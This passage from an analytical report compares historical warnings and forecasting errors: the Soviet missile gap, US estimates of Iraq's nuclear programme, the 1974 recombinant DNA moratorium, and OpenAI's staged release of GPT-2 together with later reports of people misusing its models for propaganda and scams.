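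Army and Navy intelligence took the missing evidence as a sign that there were few missiles. In 1960 they forecast about 50 for mid-1961, and in June 1961 they estimated only "a few". Kaplan gives two reasons why hardly anyone at the CIA or in the Air Force believed them. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, so a low estimate suited them. The head of naval intelligence had also refused for years to accept that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb in 1949. His colleagues remembered that mistake, which made them readier to reject a missile estimate that was much more accurate than their own.

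### The British estimates

British analysts worked from much the same raw intelligence as the Americans, and their estimates of Soviet ICBMs were more accurate. In May 1959 the Joint Intelligence Committee, which prepares agreed assessments for the British government, concluded that its evidence did not confirm Soviet press claims that long-range missiles were in production. A month later, CIA analysts who had studied Khrushchev's boasts accepted as fact that mass production had begun.

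The estimates differed mainly because the two sides made different assumptions. The British expected a longer delay between testing a missile and deploying it. They also had information that the Soviet Union was slowing its ICBM programme to prioritise space launches, so Soviet success in space gave them a reason to expect fewer missiles, at least for a time. But the British were not better forecasters in general. That same spring they thought hundreds of ICBMs might be available by 1962, and for most of the period they estimated poorly the medium-range missiles that could reach Britain.

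### What the alarm set in motion

In November 1957 a committee under Rowan Gaither, which Eisenhower had originally asked to study civil defence, warned that American bombers were vulnerable to a surprise missile attack. The Air Force spread its bombers over more bases and kept some of them in the air. Bird and Bird record that the government also started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once, and gave new support to science and college students.

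Not all of this was waste, because missiles in hardened silos or on submarines could survive an attack and would be useful whenever a large Soviet force appeared. The Soviet force did begin to grow, reaching 38 launchers by mid-1962 and 91 by mid-1963. The case for matching Soviet numbers was much weaker, because it relied on an estimate that was too high by a factor of 35 or more. In 1958 the United States planned to have 65 Atlas missiles by 1961. Critics thought this schedule was dangerously slow, but it would have given the country about sixteen missiles for every Soviet launcher.

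Even careful analysts could not easily see the overestimate. Strategists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, tested their conclusions by assuming that the Soviet Union would attack with 150 or 250 missiles instead of 500, which they thought was a cautious range. They did not know that some agencies were forecasting 50, because the CIA had stopped sending its estimates to contractors in 1958 and RAND saw mainly the Air Force's figures.

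Symington and other Democrats, including John F. Kennedy, made the missile gap an issue in the 1960 presidential campaign. Eisenhower could not answer them fully without revealing the U-2 flights. RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) argues that the mistaken belief influenced the election, which Kennedy won very narrowly, and set patterns for the rest of the arms race. The claim about the election is plausible, but many other issues could also have influenced such a close contest.

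### How the error ended

In February 1958 Eisenhower approved a secret programme of photographic satellites called Corona. It failed repeatedly before its first full success in August 1960, when a single mission brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. By then the U-2 flights had stopped, because Soviet forces had shot one down on 1 May.

During 1961 analysts established that working Soviet launch sites closely resembled the ones at the test range, so a clear photograph of a suspected site with no similar buildings became good evidence that no missiles were there. That spring Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who was spying for Britain and the United States, reported that the missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev was bluffing. In September the analysts cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, which was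 still too high.

Some officers in the Air Force's bomber command did not accept this. They argued that the Soviet Union had hidden its missiles in barns and medieval monasteries, and that a launch site could look like anything. No photograph could count against that theory. Supporters of invading Iraq later made a similar argument about hidden weapons.

### Why launching a satellite was poor evidence of mass production

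The Soviet Union built few of these missiles because the rocket that launched Sputnik was a bad weapon. It was huge, needed an enormous amount of ground equipment, and burned a very cold liquid fuel that crews could not leave in it for long. American analysts later concluded that Soviet leaders had decided at some point in 1958 to deploy only a handful and wait for a better design. The rocket remained the mainstay of the Soviet space programme, where its size was an advantage and it did not have to be ready to launch at short notice.

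Sputnik was evidence that Soviet engineers could build a powerful, working rocket. It gave little indication of how many the country would make, which depended on cost, factories and decisions in Moscow. Sherman Kent, who headed the office that produced the estimates, drew this distinction in a February 1961 note that the CIA later found in its files. He thought his analysts were on fairly firm ground about testing and performance, but on "very different ground" about production and deployment. He would have preferred to give no numbers, but felt he had to because the ICBM was the one threat the United States could not counter.

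Eisenhower doubted the numbers from the start, and he too was reasoning from a past error. In 1958 he asked an aide, Andrew Goodpaster, to find out what had happened to the Soviet bombers that analysts had forecast a few years earlier. Goodpaster found that the forecast had assumed high rates of production and a second factory that the Soviet Union never built. This was a good reason to doubt the missile forecast, because many of the same analysts had again measured factory floor space, assumed that output would rise as workers gained experience, and added factories nobody had seen.

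## Iraq's nuclear programme, 1991 to 2003: the argument used to justify a war

In a speech to a veterans' organisation in Nashville on 26 August 2002, Vice President Dick Cheney used a past surprise to argue for confronting Iraq (White House, *Vice President Speaks at VFW 103rd National Convention*, 2002). He said that many in the government expected the Iraqi president, Saddam Hussein, to have nuclear weapons "fairly soon", though nobody could say when. Cheney had been defence secretary before the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. He said that top intelligence analysts had told him then that Saddam was at least five and perhaps ten years away from a nuclear weapon, but that the government learned after the war that he had been perhaps one year away. Later in the speech Cheney concluded that "the risks of inaction are far greater than the risk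 of action".

President George W. Bush made the same argument on 7 October, in the week Congress voted on authorising force. In his *Address to the Nation on Iraq From Cincinnati, Ohio* (Bush, 2002), he said that Iraq had been thought to be eight to ten years from a nuclear weapon before the Gulf War, but would probably have had one by 1993. He called waiting the riskiest option. Cheney repeated the story four days before the invasion, in NBC News' *Interview with Vice-President Dick Cheney* (2003), saying that the forecast had been eight to ten years when Iraq was only one or two years away.

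Cheney's version of the argument was fuller than most. He argued that the error was likely to recur because Saddam's government was very good at deceiving outsiders. He also argued against waiting for proof, saying that once Saddam had a bomb, confronting him would be far harder, and people who now wanted to wait would say it was too late.

### The surprise of 1991

The surprise Cheney described was real. A commission led by former senator Charles Robb and Judge Laurence Silberman reported to Bush in March 2005 on what had gone wrong with American intelligence. Its chapter on Iraq, *Case Study*, describes an estimate from November 1990, when analysts judged that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s because they had not detected a formal, coordinated weapons programme. After the 1991 Gulf War, they learned that Iraq had been working on several ways of enriching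 uranium, which means concentrating the rare isotope that a bomb needs. They concluded that Iraq had been much closer to a weapon than almost anyone had thought.

Iraq hid its nuclear programme until the early summer of 1991, when it admitted to a large pre-war effort after the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, confronted it with enrichment components. It held back much of the detail until 1995, when Hussein Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law and the former head of his weapons industries, defected. His defection helped to show that analysts had also underestimated Iraq's production of biological agent. Before the 1991 war they had thought Iraq might have made up to 1,000 litres, but in 1995 it admitted to 30,165.

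Inspectors established that analysts had missed most of a nuclear programme that already existed in Iraq. The "perhaps a year" in Cheney's speech is less certain, because coalition aircraft had bombed nearly all the main nuclear facilities and nobody can check when Iraq would have finished a bomb. Cheney's estimate was another forecast, as the difference between his figures and Bush's suggests.

### A decade of trying not to be fooled again

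The discovery made analysts wary, but their judgements stayed accurate for most of the 1990s. In 1994 they agreed that Iraq was determined to rebuild its nuclear programme in secret but had not yet begun. In October 1997 they thought Iraq would need five to seven years from the start of work to produce enough material for a weapon. They had no firm evidence that work had started, but six years after the war they could not be sure that it had not. UN inspectors left in 1998 after Saddam blocked their work. Analysts then noted that Iraq could more easily rebuild in secret, but as late as December 2000 they saw no sign that it had taken major steps.

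US intelligence agencies changed their view in 2001, when they learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. The National Intelligence Council, which oversees the agencies' joint estimates, later observed that analysts in 2002 feared "a surprise similar to the one in 1991". The key judgements of the October 2002 estimate, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction*, reflect the same fear. The agencies wrote that they were seeing only a portion of Iraq's efforts, and cited what was discovered after the Gulf War as proof of how much it could hide. In the next sentence they admitted that they lacked specific information on many key aspects of the programmes.

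The commission concluded that analysts had shifted the burden of proof by asking for evidence that Iraq had no weapons rather than evidence that it had them. The official American position was that Iraq had to show it had disarmed, which was a fair demand, since its government had lied to inspectors. But the commissioners thought analysts needed a more neutral standard, because their job was to work out what was probably true. Nuclear analysts at the CIA told them that only specific information from a very well-placed and reliable human source could have led them to conclude that Iraq was not rebuilding its programme. According to post-war investigators, only a handful of Saddam's closest advisers knew of some of his decisions to stop. The evidence the analysts required was therefore almost impossible to get.

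### The aluminium tubes

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas inside a fast-turning tube called a rotor. The heavier atoms drift outwards, and the lighter ones, which a bomb needs, stay nearer the middle. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency thought Iraq wanted the aluminium tubes for rotors. The Department of Energy, which had the government's main nuclear experts, thought Iraq wanted them for a small artillery rocket, the Nasser 81.

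The evidence that the tubes were for rockets was strong. They had exactly the same dimensions as the tubes in Iraq's Nasser 81 rocket, including wall thickness, and were made of the same alloy. Iraq had declared that rocket to the IAEA in 1996, and the Department of Energy had published its dimensions in August 2001. The army's experts on conventional weapons, who told the CIA that the tubes were a poor choice for rockets, did not know those dimensions. In early September 2002 an officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, but the CIA declined because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

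Every agency agreed that the tubes could have worked as centrifuge rotors, but they would have worked badly. Tests at the Oak Ridge laboratory implied that Iraq would have to run 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges made with them to produce one bomb a year. It was trying to buy enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000 centrifuges, far more than any country secretly seeking a bomb had operated. Analysts also argued that Iraq was paying a suspiciously high price, up to $17.50 a tube, but an American manufacturer quoted the Department of Energy $19.27.

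When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts at the CIA and in the army called this a "cover story" for a nuclear purpose. The commissioners wrote that the theory had become one that "literally could not be disproved", because analysts took both confirming and contradictory facts as support. Some invented numbers illustrate the error. Suppose an analyst starts out thinking that rockets and centrifuges are equally likely. Iraq would say "rockets" in either case, so its statement should leave the chance of centrifuges at 50%. The tubes' exact match with an existing rocket is much better evidence. Such a match would be almost certain if Iraq wanted rockets, but would have a chance of perhaps 5% if it wanted centrifuges. The match should therefore lower the chance of centrifuges from 50% to about 5%.

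Now suppose the analyst, remembering 1991, thinks there is a 40% chance that Iraq would disguise centrifuge tubes by copying a rocket's dimensions. The match should still lower the estimated chance that the tubes were for centrifuges, to about 29%. A history of deception can weaken contrary evidence, but it can't turn that evidence into support unless the deceiver was more likely to produce it than an honest government.

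Iraq had specified the tubes more precisely than a simple rocket seemed to need, which even the Department of Energy found odd. But the tubes would also have needed substantial changes to work in centrifuges. Investigators later found that Iraqi engineers had tightened the specifications partly in the hope of making the rockets more accurate and partly because they were afraid of a demanding boss.

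### The estimate and what investigators found

In the October 2002 estimate, most US intelligence agencies judged with moderate confidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They thought that unless stopped, Iraq would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade, though it was unlikely to have one before 2007 to 2009. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented. After the invasion, the United States sent a large team, the Iraq Survey Group, to look for the weapons. The group's key findings, published in 2004 and beginning with *Regime Strategic Intent*, contradict nearly all of the estimate.

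| | Estimate of October 2002 | Iraq Survey Group |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Programme under way again; weapon probably this decade | Programme ended in 1991; ability to restart it decayed |
| Biological | Weapons in hand, with mobile factories | Weapons apparently destroyed in 1991 and 1992; no evidence of mobile factories |
| Chemical | New production; probably a stockpile of up to 500 tonnes | Stockpile destroyed in 1991; no credible sign of later production |
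| Missiles | Ranges beyond the UN limit | Ranges beyond the UN limit |

The nuclear warning was therefore a false alarm, because Iraq was not building a bomb. There was still a real long-term risk, because Saddam had not lost interest. He kept his nuclear scientists in related jobs, and senior officials assumed that he would restart the programme once the UN lifted its economic sanctions. The investigators thought he eventually wanted to counter Iran but put ending sanctions first.

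Analysts had missed a large Iraqi nuclear programme in 1990, but in 2002 they reported one that did not exist, so correcting the later forecast for the earlier error would have made it worse. By Cheney's figures, the earlier analysts had overstated the time Iraq needed to build a bomb by a factor of five to ten. Dividing the later forecast of five to seven years by the same factor gives between six months and a year and a half, which means Iraq would have had a bomb by about the spring of 2004.

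### How far the suspicion was reasonable

The commissioners thought it was reasonable for analysts to suspect Iraq. Saddam had used chemical weapons, had hidden programmes before and after the Gulf War, and had obstructed inspectors for years. Other countries' intelligence services also believed that he possessed banned weapons. But the commissioners complained that the hypothesis had "hardened into a presumption", which made analysts readier to accept bad evidence. Silberman later called it a grave mistake to go from Saddam's past behaviour to "90 percent certainty" that he had the weapons.

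Ellen Laipson, who was vice chair of the National Intelligence Council until 2002, largely agreed when she reviewed the report in the Arms Control Association's *The Robb-Silberman Report, Intelligence, and Nonproliferation*. She thought it would have been startling for an analyst to argue that Saddam had given up, since there was so much evidence of his defiance. She added that analysts see it as their job to warn and rarely speculate that things might be better than they look. According to the Wilson Center's *The WMD Commission Report*, a summary of a public discussion of the findings, analysts never worked out what Iraq would look like without weapons of mass destruction. The commissioners doubted that doing so would have changed the conclusion, but it might have made analysts examine their sources more strictly and admit how little they had.

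False reports about biological weapons also influenced the judgement on chemical weapons. Almost all the evidence for mobile biological factories came from a single informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the commission that he and his colleagues had been coming to believe that Iraq did not have much of a chemical programme, until Curveball's reports changed their minds. They reasoned that a government hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones as well.

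People disagree about how much of this came from the memory of 1991, because the White House plainly wanted a case against Iraq. The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed any assessment. Carnegie Endowment (2005), a critique from a Washington research institute, rejected that finding and described how the CIA's weapons centre forced out two analysts after they had questioned its assessments. One of them asked for a reassessment while working in Iraq, presumably after the invasion, so his case is better evidence about the CIA's management than about the 2002 estimate. A Department of Energy analyst made a more telling admission. The department had rejected the nuclear explanation of the tubes but still agreed, on much thinner evidence, that Iraq was rebuilding its programme. The analyst denied that anyone had applied pressure, but told the commission that the department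 "didn't want to come out before the war" and say otherwise.

Politics cannot be the whole explanation, because the dispute over the tubes began in 2001, more than a year before Cheney's speech. Fear of a second surprise had also shaped estimates under the previous president, but until 2001 it had produced only caution. The strong conclusion came when that fear combined with an ambiguous purchase and the prospect of war.

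### What inspectors had found before the invasion

UN inspectors returned to Iraq on 27 November 2002. Two months later Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the IAEA, told the Security Council that he had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme (UN News, *IAEA chief*, 2003). He expected that, with Iraq's cooperation, he could give credible assurance "within the next few months" that there was none.

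ElBaradei gave a fuller account on 7 March, recorded in the UN Security Council's *4714th meeting* (2003). His inspectors had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites. A team of centrifuge experts had traced the design of the rockets through Iraqi blueprints, purchase records and committee minutes, and concluded that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges. They attributed the odd specifications to a series of committees, which had changed them as the project stalled and restarted. Documents that seemed to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger were forgeries. The commission later noted that one of them gave the date of a meeting as Wednesday 7 July 2000, which was a Friday. Iraqi industry had also decayed so badly that restarting the programme would have been hard.

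The evidence was less clear for chemical and biological weapons. Hans Blix, who led the inspectors responsible for those weapons, told the same meeting that Iraq's cooperation had improved but had not been immediate, and that important questions remained open. He thought resolving them would take "not years, nor weeks, but months".

On 16 March Cheney told NBC News that ElBaradei was wrong, citing the surprise of 1991 as evidence that the IAEA had consistently underestimated or missed what Saddam was doing. That was a fair criticism of the agency's record before the Gulf War, when it had failed to find the programme. But inspectors now had far wider access, and IAEA (2003) reports that the agency had investigated and dismantled the programme after 1991 and had given the Security Council a coherent picture of it by 1997. The analysts who were mistaken in 1990 had been judging Iraq from outside,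 so their error was a good reason to distrust the estimates other outsiders made between 1998 and 2002. It was weak grounds for dismissing inspectors who had spent three months inside the buildings.

Cheney had a stronger example in his Nashville speech. In 1995, he said, inspectors were close to declaring Iraq's chemical and missile programmes closed when Kamil's defection led them to a chicken farm full of hidden documents. This showed that Iraq could keep secrets from inspectors. But the nuclear secrets it gave up in 1995 were about work that had ended in 1991, and officials who took the hidden records as a sign of a current nuclear programme were wrong.

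Waiting a few months would have added little nuclear risk, even if the October estimate had been right, because it put the earliest likely date for an Iraqi bomb four years away. There were two serious objections to waiting. Bush had warned that Iraq could have a bomb within a year if it bought or stole enriched uranium, and Blix and ElBaradei thought that Iraq was cooperating because of outside pressure, which might not last. The Carnegie Endowment's *WMD in Iraq* argued that war and doing nothing were not the only options, because governments could have let the inspections run or backed tougher ones with an international force. They could still have gone to war later after either course, but they could not undo an invasion. The IAEA's inspectors left on 17 March, and the invasion began three days later.

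### A hidden programme and an unbuilt technology

Iraq's nuclear programme surprised analysts in 1991 because they had not been able to see what Iraq was doing the year before, although physicists had known how to enrich uranium since the 1940s. Enrico Fermi's doubts about a chain reaction in 1939 were different, because nobody knew whether one would work. Discovering a hidden programme is a reason to look harder, because inspections can establish what a country is doing. Inspections don't help when experts misjudge how hard it is to build a technology that doesn't exist yet.

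Governments with secret weapons programmes also try to mislead outsiders, sometimes by hiding the fact that they have no weapons. Saddam Hussein wanted relief from sanctions but also wanted to look strong, especially to Iran, so he destroyed his weapons while continuing to obstruct inspectors. This made it harder to tell whether Iraq still had weapons.

In much of AI, researchers publish their methods and companies sell the results, so outsiders can test a good deal for themselves and have less reason to assume that a capability they do not find is being hidden. But companies can keep their newest systems private, and outsiders trying to assess those face some of the same difficulty as the analysts who watched Iraq.

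## Researchers holding back their own work: recombinant DNA in 1974 and GPT-2 in 2019

In 1974 and again in 2019, researchers warned about their own work and held it back before it had harmed anyone. Unlike the analysts who watched Iraq, they did not have to guess at what other people were doing. In the first case, biologists around the world stopped certain experiments on genes. In the second, the AI company OpenAI withheld GPT-2, a program that wrote text. Leo Szilard had earlier tried to hold back results on nuclear fission, but he wanted to keep them from an enemy. The biologists feared an accident, and OpenAI feared spammers and propagandists.

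### The letter of July 1974

In the early 1970s biochemists learned to cut DNA, the molecule that carries genes, at chosen points and join pieces from different organisms into what they called *recombinant DNA*. They could put it into a bacterium, which copied the foreign genes whenever it divided. They usually used *Escherichia coli*, a species that also lives in the human gut.

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Around 1960, researchers had been surprised to find that SV40 had contaminated some batches of polio vaccine, and that many vaccinated people had antibodies to it. In June 1971 Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, phoned Berg to object to his plan. Pollack later called the state of the field a "pre-Hiroshima condition", according to *Asilomar and Recombinant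 DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). Donald Fredrickson had directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, while it wrote and then relaxed the rules on recombinant DNA research.

Three years later Berg and ten other scientists published an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974). They asked scientists everywhere to join them in putting off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. They also urged caution in joining animal DNA to bacterial DNA, and asked for an NIH advisory committee and an international meeting early the next year.

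The signatories wrote that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", because hardly any data existed. They did not argue that biologists had been caught by surprise before. They accepted that the pause would delay worthwhile work. They also did not need to predict when the danger would arrive, since, if there was one, it could have come with the next experiment.

### From the pause to the guidelines

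Every laboratory observed the pause, although many scientists protested. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls it the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. Szilard's secrecy plan had collapsed in 1939 when one French team declined to join. The biologists probably did better because the National Academy of Sciences backed them, several signatories were giving up their own experiments, and the group had promised a meeting within months.

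About 150 scientists attended that meeting, held from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA and had signed the letter, called for an end to the moratorium. Maxine Singer, an NIH biochemist who had helped organise the meeting, asked him what had changed in six months. There was little new evidence, though two British bacteriologists presented results suggesting that K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was unlikely to pass its foreign genes to other gut bacteria. One of them, Ephraim Anderson, asked the panel that had proposed strict rules which of its members had experience of handling epidemic germs. They admitted that they had probably all had too little.

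Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, then asked whether anyone believed the work carried absolutely no hazard. He promoted *biological containment*, which means using bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory. On the last morning he had the participants vote on a short statement that work should go on with safeguards and that "the pause is over", and they approved it overwhelmingly. Four or five people, including Watson and Stanley Cohen, then voted against the conference's full statement. Cohen protested that he could not support wording he had not seen.

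The pause had lasted seven months. NIH adopted the statement the next day as interim rules for the laboratories it funded, and published full guidelines in 1976. The guidelines matched precautions to each experiment's estimated danger. They set four levels of physical containment, from good ordinary practice to sealed laboratories, and required weakened organisms for riskier work. They also banned some experiments.

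### What the biologists learned, and what it cost

Philippe Kourilsky, a French biologist who voted against the statement, later asked how anyone could determine the real hazard without experimenting and taking some minimum of risk. Researchers could not determine it during the pause, because the pause barred the experiments they needed. Containment let them do many of those experiments while limiting the damage if the fears were right.

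At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, specialists dismissed the idea that K-12 might become a dangerous germ. Fredrickson notes that one of the Asilomar panels had already made similar calculations, but the debate moved too fast for anyone to absorb them. Biologists also found that species exchange DNA in nature, and that animal genes contain interruptions that a cell must edit out before it can use the genes. Bacteria generally cannot do this, so they are unlikely to produce an animal protein from an unaltered animal gene. *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reported that researchers had done millions of recombinant DNA experiments without any documented harm to public health. By then, most of the work no longer needed regulation, and good high schools taught it.

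By this report's definition, the letter was a false alarm. Fredrickson objects to judging Asilomar this way. He would exclude both the harms that never came and the benefits that did, since nobody knew of either in 1975. That is the right standard for deciding whether the scientists acted reasonably, and they did. But a count of how often early warnings come true has to be based on outcomes.

The seven-month moratorium was a small burden, but the years that followed were harder. Researchers needed high-containment laboratories, which were scarce. Towns held hearings, Congress drafted bills, and opponents went to court to stop the research. Fredrickson describes half a decade of recrimination. NIH did not substantially relax the rules until the end of 1978, more than a year after Falmouth. Other critics had wanted a longer moratorium. At Asilomar, a group called Science for the People had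 circulated a letter urging that it continue until the public had a say.

In a March 1977 television interview recounted in the magazine Distillations, Berg said that speaking out had been right "in that time and place", but that he did not know what he would answer if he had it to do over again. By 1995 he and Singer were more confident. They credited the scientists' openness with heading off restrictive national legislation, and praised guidelines that began strict and loosened as knowledge grew. Both were defending a decision they had led, and nobody can observe what Congress would have done if the scientists had kept quiet. They were right that the guidelines loosened in response to evidence, but this happened slowly.

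### GPT-2 and the staged release

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a *language model*, which is a program that learns to predict the next word of a text and can therefore continue any opening it is given. The full version had 1.5 billion *parameters*, the numbers adjusted during training, and was trained on 8 million web pages. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would publish only a much smaller version, because it feared that people would use the full one to write misleading news, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, and mass-produce spam and phishing messages (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money).

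GPT-2 wrote unusually well for its time, but unevenly. On familiar topics such as Brexit it produced a reasonable passage about half the time, and it sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI withheld the model but wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision". It knew that other researchers could reproduce GPT-2, and hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give people time to discuss the consequences. The decision was also partly practice for later ones. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the AI community would one day need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and would have to create them if none existed.

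OpenAI then published larger versions in steps. Its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that this left time to weigh risks and benefits as the models grew.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A list of possible misuses |
| May | 355 million | Many others could already train a model of this size |
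| August | 774 million | More than five groups had reproduced GPT-2; 72% of one group of readers found its articles credible, against 83% for real *New York Times* articles |
| November | 1.5 billion | "No strong evidence of misuse so far"; readers rated its text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the August version |

The 72% figure slightly overstates the program's ability, because a person picked out some of the samples, as a propagandist would. In August, results like these made OpenAI more cautious. In November it was more willing to publish, because the last model's text was only slightly more credible than that of the one before. But the same readers had rated the May version's credibility at only 6.07, and a developer who compares each model only with the previous one can end up releasing a much more credible model through a series of small increases.

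Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could train GPT-2 further to write white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist or anarchist propaganda. OpenAI had seen people discuss using the model for spam and phishing, but had found no code or instructions for doing so and no actual cases. It admitted that it could not know of every threat. Like the early U-2 flights over the Soviet Union, its search could easily have missed what it was looking for. Outsiders also did not have the full model to misuse for most of those months.

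OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but judged it too inaccurate to use alone. For example, suppose a website has a million posts, 10,000 of them machine-written, and the detector misclassifies 5% of each kind. It would flag 9,500 machine-written posts and 49,500 human-written ones, so more than four in five flagged posts would be by people.

### The charge of crying wolf

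Many researchers thought the alarm was overblown. EFF, an American digital-rights organisation, criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up. VentureBeat pointed out that outsiders could not fully check the results without the model. *OpenAI*, an essay in The Gradient, urged the company to publish and quoted journalists' claims that AI research was becoming "too dangerous to release". Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, approved of a gradual release, which his institute had also chosen for its own text generator, Grover, but he questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

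The critics were largely right about GPT-2. Nobody has shown that it did serious harm, and OpenAI's main fears were still unconfirmed when it published the model after nine months. But OpenAI's list of misuses was a forecast about a type of program, and later models are a better test of that forecast.

### Propaganda and spam since then

In 2024, after ChatGPT had made far better text generators available to anyone, OpenAI began publishing reports on people misusing its models. Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence campaigns for the company, said that year that AI helped propagandists write more and translate better but did not solve their main problem, getting anyone credible to carry the message (quoted in LAist). OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes criminals and state-linked groups adding AI to their existing methods, often using several companies' models at once.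 One group, probably based in Cambodia, used ChatGPT to translate messages and invent people for a job scam, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. OpenAI also estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it to run them.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers further cases, including romance scams and several covert influence campaigns. In June 2026 the company banned two groups of accounts, probably Chinese, that had targeted American debates about AI. In August it banned a Russian group that was promoting a supposed expert institute in Israel.

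The fullest account so far is OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026. It describes two campaigns. Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, where local staff apparently did not know who employed them and seem to have written much of the centre's research. The operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of these false claims spread widely enough for officials to deny them, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). But the operators mostly used it to write reports to their superiors. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), one report described how they had posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about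 Ukraine that featured a divisive nationalist leader. A Polish news report on one event prompted a member of the European Parliament to call for an entry ban on the leader's admirers.

AI mattered more to the Iranian campaign. Its operators invented seven journalists and placed almost 100 of their articles, polished with ChatGPT, in about a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. They also generated batches of social media comments, which hardly anyone read. OpenAI said both campaigns "closely resembled" complex ones from before AI, with some of the work made easier. But Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had made the Iranian articles read as authentic, and that a few years earlier such a campaign would have struggled much more.

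These reports are incomplete because OpenAI sees only its own users and describes only the campaigns it caught. A skilled group using a freely downloadable model would not appear in them. The company also has an interest in seeming vigilant without making its product look dangerous.

Even so, all four of the misuses that OpenAI listed in 2019 have now happened. OpenAI was wrong to suggest that GPT-2 might lead to them, or at least had little evidence for it, but it correctly predicted what people would do with later models. It was less accurate about scale. It had feared deceptive text in bulk, but the bulk comments of 2026 drew little attention, while the almost 100 articles placed in real outlets did better. The harm reported so far is real but modest.

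Delaying the full release of GPT-2 for nine months in 2019 could not have done much about misuse that OpenAI began to report only in 2024. OpenAI can now limit misuse by banning accounts, because it runs its strongest models on its own computers. It gave up that option with GPT-2 when it let everyone download a copy.

### Comparing the two pauses

The biologists paused experiments that they themselves wanted to do. OpenAI could still use its model, and its decision held back outsiders who wanted to study the model or check the company's claims. This is one reason people suspected the biologists of worrying too much but suspected OpenAI of seeking publicity.

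The biologists also decided together. Eleven of them proposed the pause, the whole field kept to it, and a vote at the conference ended it, though the public had no part in these decisions. After that, NIH could enforce its rules through its grants. OpenAI acted alone in a competitive field. The software company Hugging Face and the makers of Grover chose to hold back their large models too, and by August nobody had published a model as big as the full GPT-2. But Nvidia had already trained one more than five times as large, and by November other developers had released larger models. OpenAI still finished its release schedule to provide a complete test case, although the schedule was no longer keeping anything from a determined spammer.

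In both cases, holding back was easier to undo than going ahead. OpenAI could publish its model at any time but could never recall it once published, and a biologist could not recall an escaped microbe. The guidelines that replaced the biologists' pause were harder to undo than the pause itself. In 1990 the NIH advisory committee was still considering whether to revise a definition of recombinant DNA from 1976.

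The seven-month pause in recombinant DNA experiments mainly produced a plan for doing them safely, and work under that plan later settled the biological questions. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 led to surveys of readers and tests of detectors within months. It provided much less evidence about whether propagandists would use the model, since that depended on their habits and the alternatives available to them.

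### A warning that is wrong until it is right

Warnings like OpenAI's usually seem mistaken the first few times. Scott Alexander explains why in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He gives the example of a patient who wants to try an experimental drug. His doctor says that 100 milligrams may not be safe, but he takes it and is fine. She says the same about 250 and then 500, and he is fine each time. He concludes that she is a fraud, takes 1,000 milligrams and dies. The doctor had never made a false prediction, because she said only that nobody yet knew whether the next dose was safe. Alexander thinks people make the patient's mistake when they dismiss safety tests for new AI models because smaller models proved harmless.

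The higher the probability of disaster a person warned of, the more trust she should lose when a step proves safe. Alexander compares two theories that start at even odds, one giving each step a 2% chance of disaster and the other no chance. Three safe steps multiply the weight of the first theory by 0.98<sup>3</sup>, about 0.94, so its probability falls only from 50% to 48.5%. If the first theory had given each step a 50% chance, the same three steps would cut its probability to 11%. OpenAI gave no probability for the harms it feared in 2019, so nobody can say how much the quiet that followed should count against it. Researchers have measured whether real people lose trust in these proportions.

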